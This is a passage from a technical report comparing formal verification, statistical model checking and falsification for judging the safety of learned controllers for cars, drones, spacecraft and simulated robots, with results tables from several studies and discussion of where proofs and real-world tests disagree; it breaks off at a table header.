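Vehicle avoidance shows the same pattern. CAP has the longer horizon, 13 steps against six for MBPPO, but MBPPO has the larger proved share at 50 steps, 82.6% against 73.3%. In this task, the sampled runs give the same ranking as the proved share. MBPPO was safe from 94.2% of the region and CAP from 89.5%.

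The five baselines for the three-dimensional drone form ten pairs, which give a rough idea of how often the horizon and the sampled runs agree. In five pairs, the controller with the longer horizon was also safe from more of the region over 500 steps. In three pairs, all involving CAP, it was safe from less of the region. The other two pairs tie on horizon.

In the conference version of their paper, Wu and colleagues add a sixth baseline, CBF-RL, which uses a barrier function of the kind described earlier. It has a horizon of two steps and stayed safe for 500 steps when started from 79.2% of the region. Nine pairs now agree, four disagree and two tie, and all four disagreements, including the new one, involve CAP. This is too little evidence for a general rule, particularly because the paper reports how much the reward varied between runs but not how much the results varied between repeated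 trainings. A second CAP controller, trained from a different random start, might rank differently.

### How much of VSRL's lead is safety

VSRL ranks first on both safety measures in all five tasks. The table compares it with the best baseline in each column, which is not always the same one.

| Task | Verified horizon, best baseline | Verified horizon, VSRL | Safe for 500 steps, best baseline | Safe for 500 steps, VSRL | Reward, best baseline | Reward, VSRL |
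|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 8 | 80 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 383 | 214 |
| Vehicle avoidance | 13 | 50 | 94.2% | 100.0% | 393 | 401 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 14 | 50 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 411 | 401 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 8 | 50 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 374 | 364 |
| 3D drone | 4 | 15 | 88.3% | 100.0% | 145 | 122 |

Wu and colleagues round their percentages down, so 100.0% means that no run failed. Using the sampled runs, VSRL's lead in proofs can also be roughly divided into added safety and added ease of proof. For the three-dimensional drone, the share of the region proved safe at 15 steps is 100 percentage points higher for VSRL than for PPO-PID. PPO-PID failed from about 11% of the region in sampling, so about 11 of those points are added safety. The other 89 come from states where PPO-PID was already safe but the verifier could not prove it. VSRL's lead over MBPPO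 is 59 points, of which about 25 are added safety and 34 are added ease of proof.

With moving obstacles in two dimensions, VSRL leads PPO-PID almost entirely because its controller is easier to prove safe. PPO-PID stayed safe for 50 steps when started from 99.7% of the region, but the verifier could prove this for 0.0% of the region. VSRL raised the proved share to 100% and removed the failures that occurred when starting from the other 0.3% or so.

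In lane following, VSRL improved what could be proved but earned 44% less reward than the best baseline (214 against 383). The baselines already stayed safe for the whole run when started from at least 99.9% of the region, so VSRL could remove failures from at most 0.1% of it. The reward for each step is e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance from the ideal state in lane position, angle and speed. Over 500 steps, a reward of 383 corresponds to a steady distance of about 0.27, and a reward of 214 to about 0.85. The car may have been driving well below its target speed, which would make its motion easier to bound, but Wu and colleagues don't report speeds. In the other four tasks, VSRL's reward is close to the best baseline's, except for the three-dimensional drone, where it is about 16% lower.

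VSRL also has an advantage over the baselines because it can use several controllers. It needed only one for lane following, but two for vehicle avoidance, four for the two-dimensional drone with fixed obstacles and two with moving ones. With a single controller, the verifier could prove 97.6% of the region safe for fixed obstacles, 96.9% for moving obstacles and 74.7% for the three-dimensional drone. The last figure is still well above MBPPO's 41.1%, so training on the bounds accounts for much of the lead. Adding controllers provided the remaining 25 points. Wu and colleagues did not try giving a baseline several controllers, so how much the other methods would gain is unknown.

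Shen and Chou provide separate evidence that training can make proofs easier. During training, they penalize the total width of the certified sets, with no term for collisions or other unsafe events. In tests with 1,000 random starting sets on a drone and a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, their method gave much tighter sets than ordinary training and only slightly worse performance. The certified sets were also closer in size to sets sampled from the true dynamics, so at least part of the improvement came from reducing overestimation in the bounds.

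With narrow sets, small errors in the starting state lead to only small differences later. This can make the system more predictable and make it easier for a verifier to show that it stays away from obstacles. Training for easy proofs can therefore improve a controller's behaviour even when it prevents few failures in sampled runs. Narrow sets do not guarantee safety, however, because a controller could steer every run into the same wall.

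### Repairing a controller until the proof succeeds

VSRL trains the whole controller for verification. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) starts with a finished controller that fails verification and changes it only where the proof requires, which allows a direct comparison of the same controller before and after repair.

Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and choose one action for each cell. The verifier therefore only has to bound the motion that follows from a known action, not the output of a neural network. Bak and Tran simplified verification in a similar way by rounding the inputs of ordinary networks, but their safety proofs covered only the rounded version. ReachECO's proofs apply to the controller itself and also cover the motion between decisions.

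One task shows why a repair has to go back several steps. A car approaches another from behind and can brake at no more than 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity and far more than a road car can manage. If the gap is closing at 60 metres per second, the car needs 60² / (2 × 100) = 18 metres to avoid a collision. At 17 metres, a collision is unavoidable, but it happens almost half a second and several decisions later, so changing only the last decision before the impact would not prevent it.

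ReachECO steps boxes of states forward in time until one is about to enter an unsafe state, then searches for other actions that would keep that box safe. If it finds none, it goes back one step and searches for a safe sequence one step longer. It collects the requirements from every failure, and a solver chooses one action per cell so that together the actions meet all the requirements and stay close to the original controller. The verifier then checks the changed controller.

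Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers for the car. Before repair, each collided in between 12.2% and 33.4% of its 1,000 sampled runs. After repair, none collided in sampling, and the verifier proved all five safe for unlimited time. The proof has no time limit because the boxes eventually stopped reaching new states, so further steps could not reach any either. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, partly because collisions carry a large penalty. The researchers gave ReachECO the exact boundary beyond which a collision is unavoidable. It then took about two seconds and changed the action in about 8% of states.

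More training without a verifier was less reliable. Kresse and colleagues took a conventional network for the same task and trained it for another 200,000 steps with a reward for keeping its distance. They repeated this five times and tested each run at ten points during training. At every point, some tests that started near the boundary still ended in a collision.

### Proofs that fail without a known fault

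The second task is docking a spacecraft, whose speed limit falls from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres from the dock to 0.2 at the dock. Kresse and colleagues sampled runs from a circle 130 metres from the dock and, separately, from the smaller region that the proof had to cover.

| Controller | Safe in runs from the circle | Safe in runs from the proof region | Cells changed before the proof succeeded |
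|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 95.6% | 100.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 96.0% | 75.9% | 3,309 |

Controller 1 looks safest in sampling, but the verifier could not prove it safe until ReachECO had changed five cells. The verifier proved controller 2 safe without any changes, even though controller 2 failed in 4.4% of runs from the circle. Those failed runs began outside the region the proof covers. Controllers 2 and 3 fail at almost the same rate from the circle, but from the proof region controller 3 fails in about a quarter of runs and controller 2 in none.

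These proofs cover more than 850 steps of one second each, compared with 15 steps of 0.02 seconds for the three-dimensional drone. The spacecraft's state has four quantities instead of the drone's 12, its equations of motion are linear, and its controllers are constant within each cell. The number of steps a verifier can cover therefore depends on the system and the form of the controller, as well as on how safe the controller is. Even for the spacecraft, verifying and repairing each controller took 15 to 65 minutes.

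In the third task, a car must drive past two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier's boxes touched an unsafe state at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 of the controller's 40,000 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof succeeded. The sampled runs almost never entered some of the cells it changed.

Kresse and colleagues give two possible reasons for the original failure. The controller may have had a rare fault that 1,000 runs missed, or it may have been safe but the verifier's boxes were too large. The successful repair fits both explanations, because changing an action can either prevent a real collision or move an oversized box away from an obstacle. An engineer who needs only a verified controller can use the repaired one without knowing which explanation is right. An evaluator who has to rank the original against other controllers faces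 the same problem as with controller C in the invented example.

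## A verified racing car on a real track

Wu and colleagues tested their cars and drones only in simulation, but Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, also tested verified controllers on a physical car. They trained twelve neural networks to steer a small racing car round a corner and proved ten of them safe in a model of the car and its lidar. Then they drove all twelve in a real hallway of the same dimensions. One of the verified controllers hit a wall in all ten of its runs, while one they had failed to verify was safe in eight of ten.

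### The car and its lidar

The car, a one-tenth-scale racer called the F1/10, drives at constant throttle through a hallway with right-angle turns. Ten times a second, the network receives distances from the lidar and returns a steering angle between −15° and 15°. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but these controllers use only 21 because verification work grows exponentially with the number of rays. With 41 rays, the verifier finished 98 of the 100 parts of the proof for one small network and failed on a larger one, and with 61 rays it did not prove anything.

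Ivanov and colleagues describe the car by its position (x, y), its speed v and its heading θ. With throttle u and steering angle δ, these change at the rates

ẋ = v cos θ

ẏ = v sin θ

v̇ = 1.633 × (0.2 × (u − 4) − v)

θ̇ = v tan δ / 0.45

The throttle is fixed at 16, so the speed approaches 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 metres per second. At full steering, the car follows a circle with a radius of 0.45 / tan 15°, or about 1.7 metres. A right-angle turn at top speed therefore takes at least 1.1 seconds, or about eleven steering decisions, and a few bad readings near the corner could cause a crash.

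The lidar model calculates each reading from the car's position and the surrounding walls. If a wall is d metres away and a ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the reading is d / cos φ. For a wall one metre away, that gives 3.86 metres at 75° and 4.13 metres at 76°. One degree of uncertainty in the car's heading can make a reading uncertain by 27 cm, which makes it hard to keep the bounds tight. Near a corner, the verifier may also be unable to determine which of two walls a ray hits, so it must follow both possibilities separately.

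The property is that the car, starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway, never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during the first seven seconds. In that time it rounds one corner and gets about halfway along the next stretch. On the real track, a run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, so the proofs required a wider margin than the tests did.

To prove the property, the researchers used a tool called Verisig. It converts the network into an equivalent system of equations, combines these equations with those for the car and the lidar, and passes the result to a second program that bounds the reachable states. Only about a tenth of the computing time went on the network, and the rest went on the car and its lidar.

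### Piece size as a graded score

The verifier could not handle the whole 20 cm starting range at once, so Ivanov and colleagues cut it into pieces and verified each separately. They began with 40 pieces of 0.5 cm. If the proof failed, they tried 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm, and they gave up on a controller after ten hours at the smallest size. The largest piece size at which the proof succeeds is a graded score of how hard the controller is to prove safe.

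An invented example shows how the score works. Suppose the car has 50 cm of room to spare, and the verifier's bounds on its position widen by a fixed percentage at each of the 70 steps. At 5% a step, the bounds widen about 30-fold, so a 0.5 cm piece grows to 15 cm and the proof succeeds. At 7%, they widen about 114-fold. A 0.5 cm piece then grows to 57 cm, which is too wide, but a 0.2 cm piece grows to 23 cm, which fits. At 10%, even a 0.1 cm piece grows to 79 cm, so the proof fails at all three sizes.

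The researchers interpret a smaller piece size as a sign that a controller is more sensitive to small changes in its inputs, although loose bounds could also be the cause. In simulation, two of the controllers that needed 0.2 cm pieces took very different paths depending on where they started, which supports the researchers' interpretation for those two.

### Ten runs with reflections covered and ten without

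The real hallway had reflective surfaces, which the lidar model did not include. When a ray bounces off such a surface, the lidar registers no obstacle in that direction. The researchers therefore tested every controller ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times in the unaltered hallway.

They had trained the controllers with two algorithms. DDPG trains one network to steer and a second, the critic, to predict future reward. TD3 is a later version that uses two critics to make training more stable. For each algorithm, they trained three controllers with two layers of 64 neurons and three with two layers of 128.

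| Controller | Piece size of the proof | Safe runs out of 10, covered | Safe runs out of 10, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64×64, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG 64×64, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG 64×64, no. 3 | not proved | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 128×128, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 128×128, no. 2 | 0.2 cm | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG 128×128, no. 3 | not proved | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 64×64, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 8 | 9 |
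| TD3 64×64, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 64×64, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 128×128, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 128×128, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 5 |
| TD3 128×128, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |

With the surfaces covered, the ten verified controllers were safe in 90 of 100 runs and the two unverified ones in 19 of 20. With the surfaces uncovered, the verified controllers were safe in 64 of 100 runs and the unverified ones in 8 of 20.

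Ivanov and colleagues conclude from the covered runs that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour where the track matched the model. Verified controllers were usually safe in these runs, but unverified controllers were just as safe, so the runs give no evidence that verified controllers were safer than unverified ones. The verified controllers crashed in a tenth of their covered runs, although the proofs ruled out every collision in the model. The researchers attribute these crashes to lidar faults that they could not fully eliminate.

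On the uncovered track, the verified controllers look safer as a group, but the comparison includes only two unverified controllers. One was safe in eight runs and the other in none, so a third could have raised or lowered their average considerably.

The sharpest reversal is between two DDPG controllers of the same size. The verifier proved number 1 safe but never proved number 3 safe. On the track, number 3 was safe in ten covered runs and eight uncovered ones, compared with nine and none for number 1. The difference of one covered run is too small to matter, but if the two were equally safe on the uncovered track, a gap of eight runs would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. Chance is an unlikely explanation even allowing for the fact that this is the most striking of the 20 possible pairings of a verified controller with an unverified one.

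Smaller differences between controllers are much less certain. A controller that is safe in 70% of runs would still have about a 15% chance of being safe in at least nine out of ten. One entry in the table is also in doubt, because the published paper reports five safe runs on the uncovered track for TD3 128×128 number 2, while the preprint, *Case Study* by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), reports nine. If nine is right, the verified controllers' total on that track rises from 64 to 68.

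### What the piece size adds

On the uncovered track, controllers verified with 0.5 cm pieces were safe in 52 of 70 runs (74%), and those that needed 0.2 cm pieces were safe in 12 of 30 (40%). A pass-or-fail verdict would not have shown this difference, because all ten controllers passed verification.

But the piece size is closely tied to the training algorithm. The verifier proved all six TD3 controllers at 0.5 cm, and they were safe in 50 of 60 uncovered runs, compared with 22 of 60 for DDPG. Among the DDPG controllers, a larger piece size did not mean safer driving. The one proved at 0.5 cm was safe in 2 of 10 runs, the three proved at 0.2 cm in 12 of 30, and the two unproved ones in 8 of 20. The training algorithm alone would have predicted the results at least as well as the piece size.

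The two explanations may be connected. TD3 may produce networks that respond more smoothly to their inputs, which would make them easier to bound and perhaps less affected by a bad reading. Testing this would require TD3 controllers that are hard to verify and more DDPG controllers that are easy to verify.

The score also depends on the verifier and the researchers' effort. In the preprint, Ivanov and colleagues list DDPG 128×128 numbers 1 and 2 as unproved, and the verifier crashed on TD3 128×128 number 3. By the published version, they had proved all three, and the score for DDPG 64×64 number 2 had improved from 0.2 cm to 0.5 cm. The real-track results are identical for eleven of the twelve controllers, so the two papers probably describe the same networks. In the preprint's tables, the seven controllers proved at that time were safe in 47 of 70 uncovered runs and the other five in 29 of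 50, a much narrower gap than in the published paper.

### Missing rays near the corner

The researchers checked their lidar model against real scans from a stationary car. More than 90% of the rays that did not hit a reflective surface were within 5 cm of the prediction, but the model could not describe rays that failed to return. If a ray hits a wall one metre away and does not return, the network receives the lidar's maximum range of five metres, as if there were a gap in the wall.

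Ivanov and colleagues tested whether lost rays could explain the crashes by simulating four of the verified controllers again, this time with five randomly chosen rays missing near the corner.

| Controller | Safe in simulation with missing rays | Safe on the uncovered track |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64×64, no. 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG 128×128, no. 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3 64×64, no. 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
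| TD3 128×128, no. 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The simulation ranks the controllers in the same order as the real runs, apart from the tie at the bottom of the table. The percentages also agree about as well as ten runs allow. Even the largest gap, 24% against none, could be chance, since a controller that is safe 24% of the time has a 6% chance of crashing in all ten runs. However, the researchers designed the simulated fault after seeing a scan that had led to a crash, so the simulation explains the crashes but did not predict them. They also tried to train a controller that could cope with missing rays, but neither algorithm produced one.

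The proofs for all four controllers were correct, and each held for every starting point in the 20 cm range, but only for a lidar that always detects the wall. The covered runs, an average-case test, had a similar limit because they used a real lidar but with few reflections. DDPG 64×64 number 1 was safe in nine of them, then crashed in all ten uncovered runs. Because a proof applies only to its model and an average only to the conditions tested, neither measure included the fault that caused most of the crashes.

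Results in the covered runs may still have partly predicted results in the uncovered ones. The four controllers that were safe in all ten covered runs were safe in 34 of 40 uncovered runs, compared with 38 of 80 for the other eight. But six of those eight were unsafe in only one covered run, so this pattern could easily be luck.

### Rankings that change with the lidar model

The same group, with various co-authors, has since tried to include lidar faults in the assessment. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) trained six controllers for the car and simulated each 50,000 times with each of three lidar models. The first was almost ideal, with a little noise. The second dropped five random rays for the whole run. The third was a neural network trained to imitate the real scans from 2020.

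Each controller's score is the safety margin it kept in 90% of its runs, with the sign reversed so that higher numbers are worse. A positive score means the car broke the safety rule in more than about one run in ten.

| Controller | Near-ideal lidar | Five missing rays | Learned faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DDPG) | −0.091 | 0.111 | 0.122 |
| 2 (TD3) | −0.059 | 0.084 | 0.085 |
| 3 (DDPG) | −0.037 | 0.165 | 0.119 |
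| 4 (DDPG) | −0.091 | 0.026 | 0.106 |
| 5 (TD3) | −0.067 | 0.041 | 0.080 |
| 6 (TD3) | −0.050 | 0.030 | 0.055 |

All six controllers are safe with the near-ideal lidar and unsafe with either kind of fault. Controller 1 narrowly has the best score in the first column but the worst in the last, while Controller 6 is fifth in the first column and best in the last. Cleaveland and colleagues found little correlation between performance with the near-ideal lidar and with faults. The two fault models agree better with each other, which suggests that even a crude simulation of the right fault is more useful for ranking controllers than very many runs without it.

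Controller 4 is an exception, because it has the best score with five missing rays but only the fourth best with learned faults. In a comparison of only the very worst runs with missing rays, it fell behind several of the others. Its rare bad runs were therefore a warning sign that the 90% score did not reflect.

Rankings can mostly hold from one model to another when the two models are more alike. In the same study, four controllers guided an underwater vehicle along a pipeline, first in a simplified simulation and then in a detailed one. By the same 90% score, only the two best controllers changed places, and their scores were nearly equal in both simulations.

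### Proofs that include sensor faults

A verifier can also check a model that includes the lidar faults. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) used 115 of the real runs to train a network that predicts which rays the lidar will lose at each position and heading. It then simulated four of the 2020 controllers with these predicted faults and compared the results with the real track. In the version later used for the proof, the controllers were safe in 88%, 92%, 98% and 29% of simulated runs, and the paper reports that they were safe in 80%, 90%, 90% and 0% of real runs.

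The model therefore identified the controller that always crashed. It also gave a high score to DDPG 64×64 number 3, which was safe in eight uncovered runs although nobody had proved it safe. The paper describes all four controllers as already verified, but the 2020 tables list two of them as unproved. The paper also gives 90% for TD3 128×128 number 2, which supports the preprint's figure of nine safe runs.

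Waite and colleagues then added a second small network, a denoiser, which converts a faulty scan into an estimate of what an ideal lidar would have measured. With it, they proved that TD3 64×64 number 2 gets round the corner safely from the same 20 cm starting range under the predicted faults. The 2020 proof for this controller divided the starting range into 40 pieces, while the new one needed 8,236, with an average width of about 0.002 cm. Each of the new pieces took about three hours of computing.

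This proof covers a fault that the 2020 model left out, but it still depends on how well the new model predicts real faults. The fault network got every ray right in only 87% of scans, and the researchers measured this on its training data because they had too few runs to set any aside. They did not drive the car with the denoiser, so nobody has checked the new proof on the track.

An alternative to learning the faults ray by ray is to bound the error in what the car infers from its sensors. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) did this for the same model of the car, with a network that estimates its position and heading relative to a planned path. They measured the estimation errors in simulated runs and found most of them near the corner, so they divided the hallway into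 regions and set a separate error bound for each. This kept large errors at the corner from loosening the bounds elsewhere. Together, the bounds hold for a whole run with 95% confidence.

With these bounds, the verifier showed that the car stays about 21 cm from the walls for five seconds. That would fail the 30 cm rule of 2020, although the starting area was larger and the controller was different. The guarantee covers only errors like those in the simulated runs, so the 95% figure no longer applies if a real hallway has reflections that the simulation lacks.

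*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) considers the worst error within a given limit, so its method does not require the probability of each error. Someone still has to choose a limit that real errors will not exceed. The paper's test cases are a taxiing aircraft and a rover. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), on controllers that steer from images, states that its proofs suit simulated settings and would need further guarantees to apply to real ones.

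### A certified drone in front of a fan

A model can also be wrong about things other than sensors. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, compared three controllers on a physical four-rotor drone. One was a conventional controller with a mathematical proof of safety, based on a simplified linear model of the drone's motion. The other two were neural networks checked with random simulated runs, which gave 99% confidence that the chance of failure was at most 1%.

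The three controllers performed about equally well in a detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer. On the real drone, the conventional controller took longer to complete the course, and it failed when the researchers turned on a powerful fan, while both networks finished. Its proof assumed no disturbances and a linear model that matched the real drone exactly, so it did not cover these conditions.

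Curcio and colleagues also propose grading a controller by the size of the region of starting states over which it passes their statistical check. Their training method enlarges this region in stages. For the quadrotor, the final region was 224 times as large as the one covered by the mathematical proof. In the manufacturer's simulator, networks from the first stage crashed or failed to complete the course, while those from the last stage completed it.

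The researchers conclude that a large verified region is essential for a controller to work outside the simulator it trained in. But the networks from the last stage had also trained for longer and on harder cases, so the comparison does not show the effect of the region's size alone. The score also could not distinguish between the two final networks, because both passed the check over the same enlarged region. On the real drone, the one trained with noisy sensors and motors flew more smoothly and followed the course more closely, with and without the fan.

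## Statistical guarantees and searches for failures

The guarantee for the neural networks that flew the drone in front of the fan rested on random simulated runs, not on a proof about every state. Unlike a plain average, this kind of statistical verification limits how wrong the estimate is likely to be, but it still allows some failures that a proof would rule out. To find failures rather than bound their frequency, an evaluator can use falsification, a directed search for runs that break a rule.

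### What 459 clean runs show

Suppose a controller fails in a share p of the runs drawn from some distribution. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a controller with p of ε or more, that chance is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The evaluator picks n large enough that

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ

and accepts a controller only if all n runs succeed. This test accepts a controller that fails in a share ε or more of its runs at most a share δ of the time. That is what it means to show a failure probability below ε at confidence 1 − δ. Solving for n gives

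n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 458.2, so 459 runs are enough. At 99% confidence, n is roughly 4.6/ε, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 46,050 runs. The number of runs does not depend on the size of the network or the complexity of the system, so the method still works where verifiers run out of time.

The result applies only to the distribution that produced the runs. In the invented example near the start, controller A errs on 2% of the line and in 4% of visits in normal use, while controller B errs on 40% of the line but in only 0.08% of visits. If the evaluator tests 459 states drawn from normal use, B passes 69% of the time and A almost never does. If the evaluator draws the states evenly along the line, both almost always fail. A statistical guarantee therefore weights states the same way as an average-case metric with the same sampling distribution,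 and can miss the same rare faults.

The test is also poor at distinguishing between controllers that rarely fail. A controller that fails on average once in 10,000 runs has a 90.5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a 99.0% chance. Both would pass in about 90% of comparisons, although one fails ten times as often. With 46,050 runs, the worse controller would pass only 1% of the time and the better one 63%.

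### Training until the test finds no failure

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds this kind of test, called statistical model checking (SMC), into a training method called an evolution strategy (ES). An evolution strategy adds a random change to one copy of the network's weights, subtracts it from another, and simulates both. After many such pairs, it moves the weights in the direction that scored better.

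A scenario in this method is a starting state together with all the random disturbances of one run. Training and testing alternate:

1. The program picks a small, varied set of scenarios.
2. The evolution strategy looks for a network that breaks no safety rule in any of them and whose lowest reward is as high as possible.
3. The program lowers that lowest reward by a small tolerance and proposes the result as a bound.
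4. It runs the network on new random scenarios. Any run that breaks a safety rule or earns less than the bound is a counterexample.
5. If there are counterexamples, the program adds them to the set and returns to step 2. If there are none, it stops.

The researchers set both ε and δ to 1%, so they can be 99% confident that at most 1% of the finished network's runs break a rule or fall below the bound. They write that their simulated humanoid never falls from any starting state, but the guarantee would still hold if it fell in up to one run in 100.

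Repeated testing could weaken the guarantee, because each round gives a bad network another chance to pass. If twenty networks each fail 1% of the time and each is tested with 459 runs, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%. But the researchers report that a network had to pass well over 1,000 runs in a row. A network that fails 1% of the time would pass a 1,000-run test about once in 23,000 tries, so 99% confidence would still hold after more than 200 rounds.

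### A guaranteed reward beside other methods' averages

The researchers compared SMC-ES with ten standard reinforcement learning algorithms on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed figures learn to run or hop.

| Task | SMC-ES, guaranteed reward | Best other method, mean reward | Place of SMC-ES among 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 11,888 (DACER) | 1 |
| Ant | 6,505 | 10,133 (TD7) | 5 |
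| Walker2d | 6,482 | 7,397 (TD7) | 3 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 4,104 (DACER) | 3 |

The table gives a guaranteed reward for SMC-ES but mean rewards for the other methods. The researchers took those means from other papers, which typically report peak performance near the end of training, averaged over five to ten random seeds. If SMC-ES's guaranteed reward is higher than another method's mean, that is strong evidence that its mean is higher too. On Humanoid, for example, its mean would be at least 12,118 even if 1% of runs earned nothing. A guaranteed reward below the other method's mean shows much less. TD7 averaged 10,133 on Ant, but the reward it could guarantee might be above or below SMC-ES's 6,505. The table therefore can't show whether ranking all 11 methods by guaranteed reward would change their order.

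SMC-ES also used far more computation. It took 16.6 hours on Humanoid with up to 1,000 processors, or about 10,900 hours on one, while the baselines with reported times took 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics card.

A separate test suggests that ranking policies by safety might give a different order from ranking them by mean reward. The researchers downloaded 25 trained policies from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection, and checked only whether they stayed safe. Six passed: four on Hopper, one on Ant and one on Walker2d. None passed on Humanoid. On Walker2d, a TD3 policy passed while the SAC and TQC policies failed, even though TD3's published mean rewards there (5,078 and 5,237) are lower than those of SAC (5,681 and 6,200) and TQC (6,137).

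This looks like a rank reversal, but the published rewards come from different networks trained with the same algorithms. Measuring the mean reward of the downloaded policies would show whether the reversal is real. A failed test also doesn't mean that a policy's failure probability is above 1%, because a single failed run is enough to fail the test. A policy that fails in 0.5% of runs would fail a 1,000-run test more than 99% of the time.

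### Zero violations on average

Another set of six tasks rewards speed but imposes a speed limit. The baselines are eight safe reinforcement learning methods, which try to keep average violations low. For each task, the table shows the baseline with the fewest violations. The SMC-ES policies passed their test on all six tasks.

| Task | SMC-ES, guaranteed reward | Baseline with fewest violations | Its mean violations | Its mean reward |
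|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,288 | CPPO-PID | 0 | 6,621 |
| Ant | 3,016 | TRPO-Lag | 3.63 | 3,157 |
| Walker2d | 3,099 | RCPO | 3.72 | 3,072 |
| Hopper | 1,574 | CUP | 5.37 | 1,716 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,956 | PPO-Lag | 0 | 3,025 |
| Swimmer | 158 | PCPO | 17.31 | 60 |

The researchers rank methods by mean violations and use reward to break ties. By that rule, SMC-ES loses to CPPO-PID on Humanoid and to PPO-Lag on HalfCheetah. An evaluator who requires a guarantee would reverse both rankings, because only SMC-ES has one.

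The zeros rest on much less evidence than the guarantees. They come from an earlier benchmark, which averaged ten assessment runs across several random seeds. At 99% confidence, ten runs without a failure rule out only failure probabilities above 37%, and fifty rule out only those above about 9%. CPPO-PID may be as safe as SMC-ES on Humanoid, and running the same test on it would help settle the question.

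Even exact figures for mean violations would not show which method fails in the fewest runs, because a controller with fewer violations on average can break a rule in more of its runs. The two lane-keeping controllers near the start of this report are an example.

The researchers then repeated training and testing with noise of about 1% in the sensors and motors. The guaranteed reward on the standard Walker2d task fell from 6,482 to 4,722, even though the new networks had trained with the noise. On the speed-limited Hopper, it rose from 1,574 to 1,644. Noise probably didn't make the task easier, so the rise more likely reflects chance in training. Differences of a few per cent in guaranteed reward are weak grounds for ranking methods.

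### The same test before hardware

Curcio and colleagues, who flew the drone, applied this test to learned controllers that had trained without it. These baselines were four versions of SAC, one plain and three with additions meant to make it safer or more stable. All four had reached comparable returns by the end of training. The table gives the simulated drone results for starting states in the original region, where the mathematical proof holds, and in the region that training had enlarged.

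| Controller | Runs with a violation, original | Runs with a violation, enlarged | Lowest return, original | Lowest return, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified network | 0% | 0% | 447.90 | 459.86 |
| SAC | 8.58% | 18.69% | 285.01 | 124.73 |
| SAC-Lyapunov | 5.26% | 14.95% | 14.86 | 19.83 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 47.62% | 54.05% | 128.05 | 5.50 |
| SAC-Residual | 14.60% | 40.65% | 36.04 | 9.15 |

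Controllers with similar training returns failed in 5% to 48% of runs from the original region. The two measures in the table also rank the controllers differently. Of the four baselines, SAC-Lyapunov had the fewest violations but the lowest worst return, because the first measure counts failures and the second depends on a single run.

The lowest observed return is also unreliable. For SAC-Lyapunov, it rose from 14.86 to 19.83 when the region grew, but the true minimum can't have risen because the larger region contains the original one. The random starts in the larger region must not have included any as bad as the worst start in the earlier sample.

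The comparison favours the verified networks, because training continued until they passed this test. Curcio and colleagues ran only the verified networks and the mathematically certified controller on hardware, so the experiments don't show whether controllers that pass the test do better on a real machine than controllers that fail it.

The guarantee can fail to reflect large differences in physical performance. In simulation, the network trained with noise had a slightly lower guaranteed reward over the enlarged region than the one trained without it, 445.24 against 447.84. On a physical cart that balances a pole, the network trained with noise earned a higher return in all six test conditions. In one condition, with the cart starting 28 cm from its target and no fan, it settled in 1.7 seconds, while the other network took 18.8.

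### Searching for a crash in cruise control

Random runs seldom reach rare failures, so falsification uses the result of each run to choose the next. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tried this in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* on traditional and learned controllers for nine industrial systems. One was adaptive cruise control, which must keep a car at a safe distance from the car ahead for 50 seconds.

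The search needs a score that measures how close a run came to breaking the rule. For cruise control, the score is the smallest value of the actual distance minus the safe distance during the run. A score of 3 means the car always had at least 3 metres to spare, and a negative score means a violation. The search algorithm changes how the car ahead accelerates and brakes, simulates the result, and uses the scores so far to pick inputs that may score lower.

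Song and colleagues first tested four cruise controllers, one traditional and three learned, on 100 random inputs each. None broke the safety rule, but at 99% confidence each controller's failure probability could still be as high as 4.5%. The traditional controller kept closest to the set speed on average.

They then ran four search algorithms 30 times each, with up to 300 simulations per run. The table shows how many runs found a violation, for cruise control and for a system that controls an engine's mix of air and fuel.

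| Controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR | Total out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
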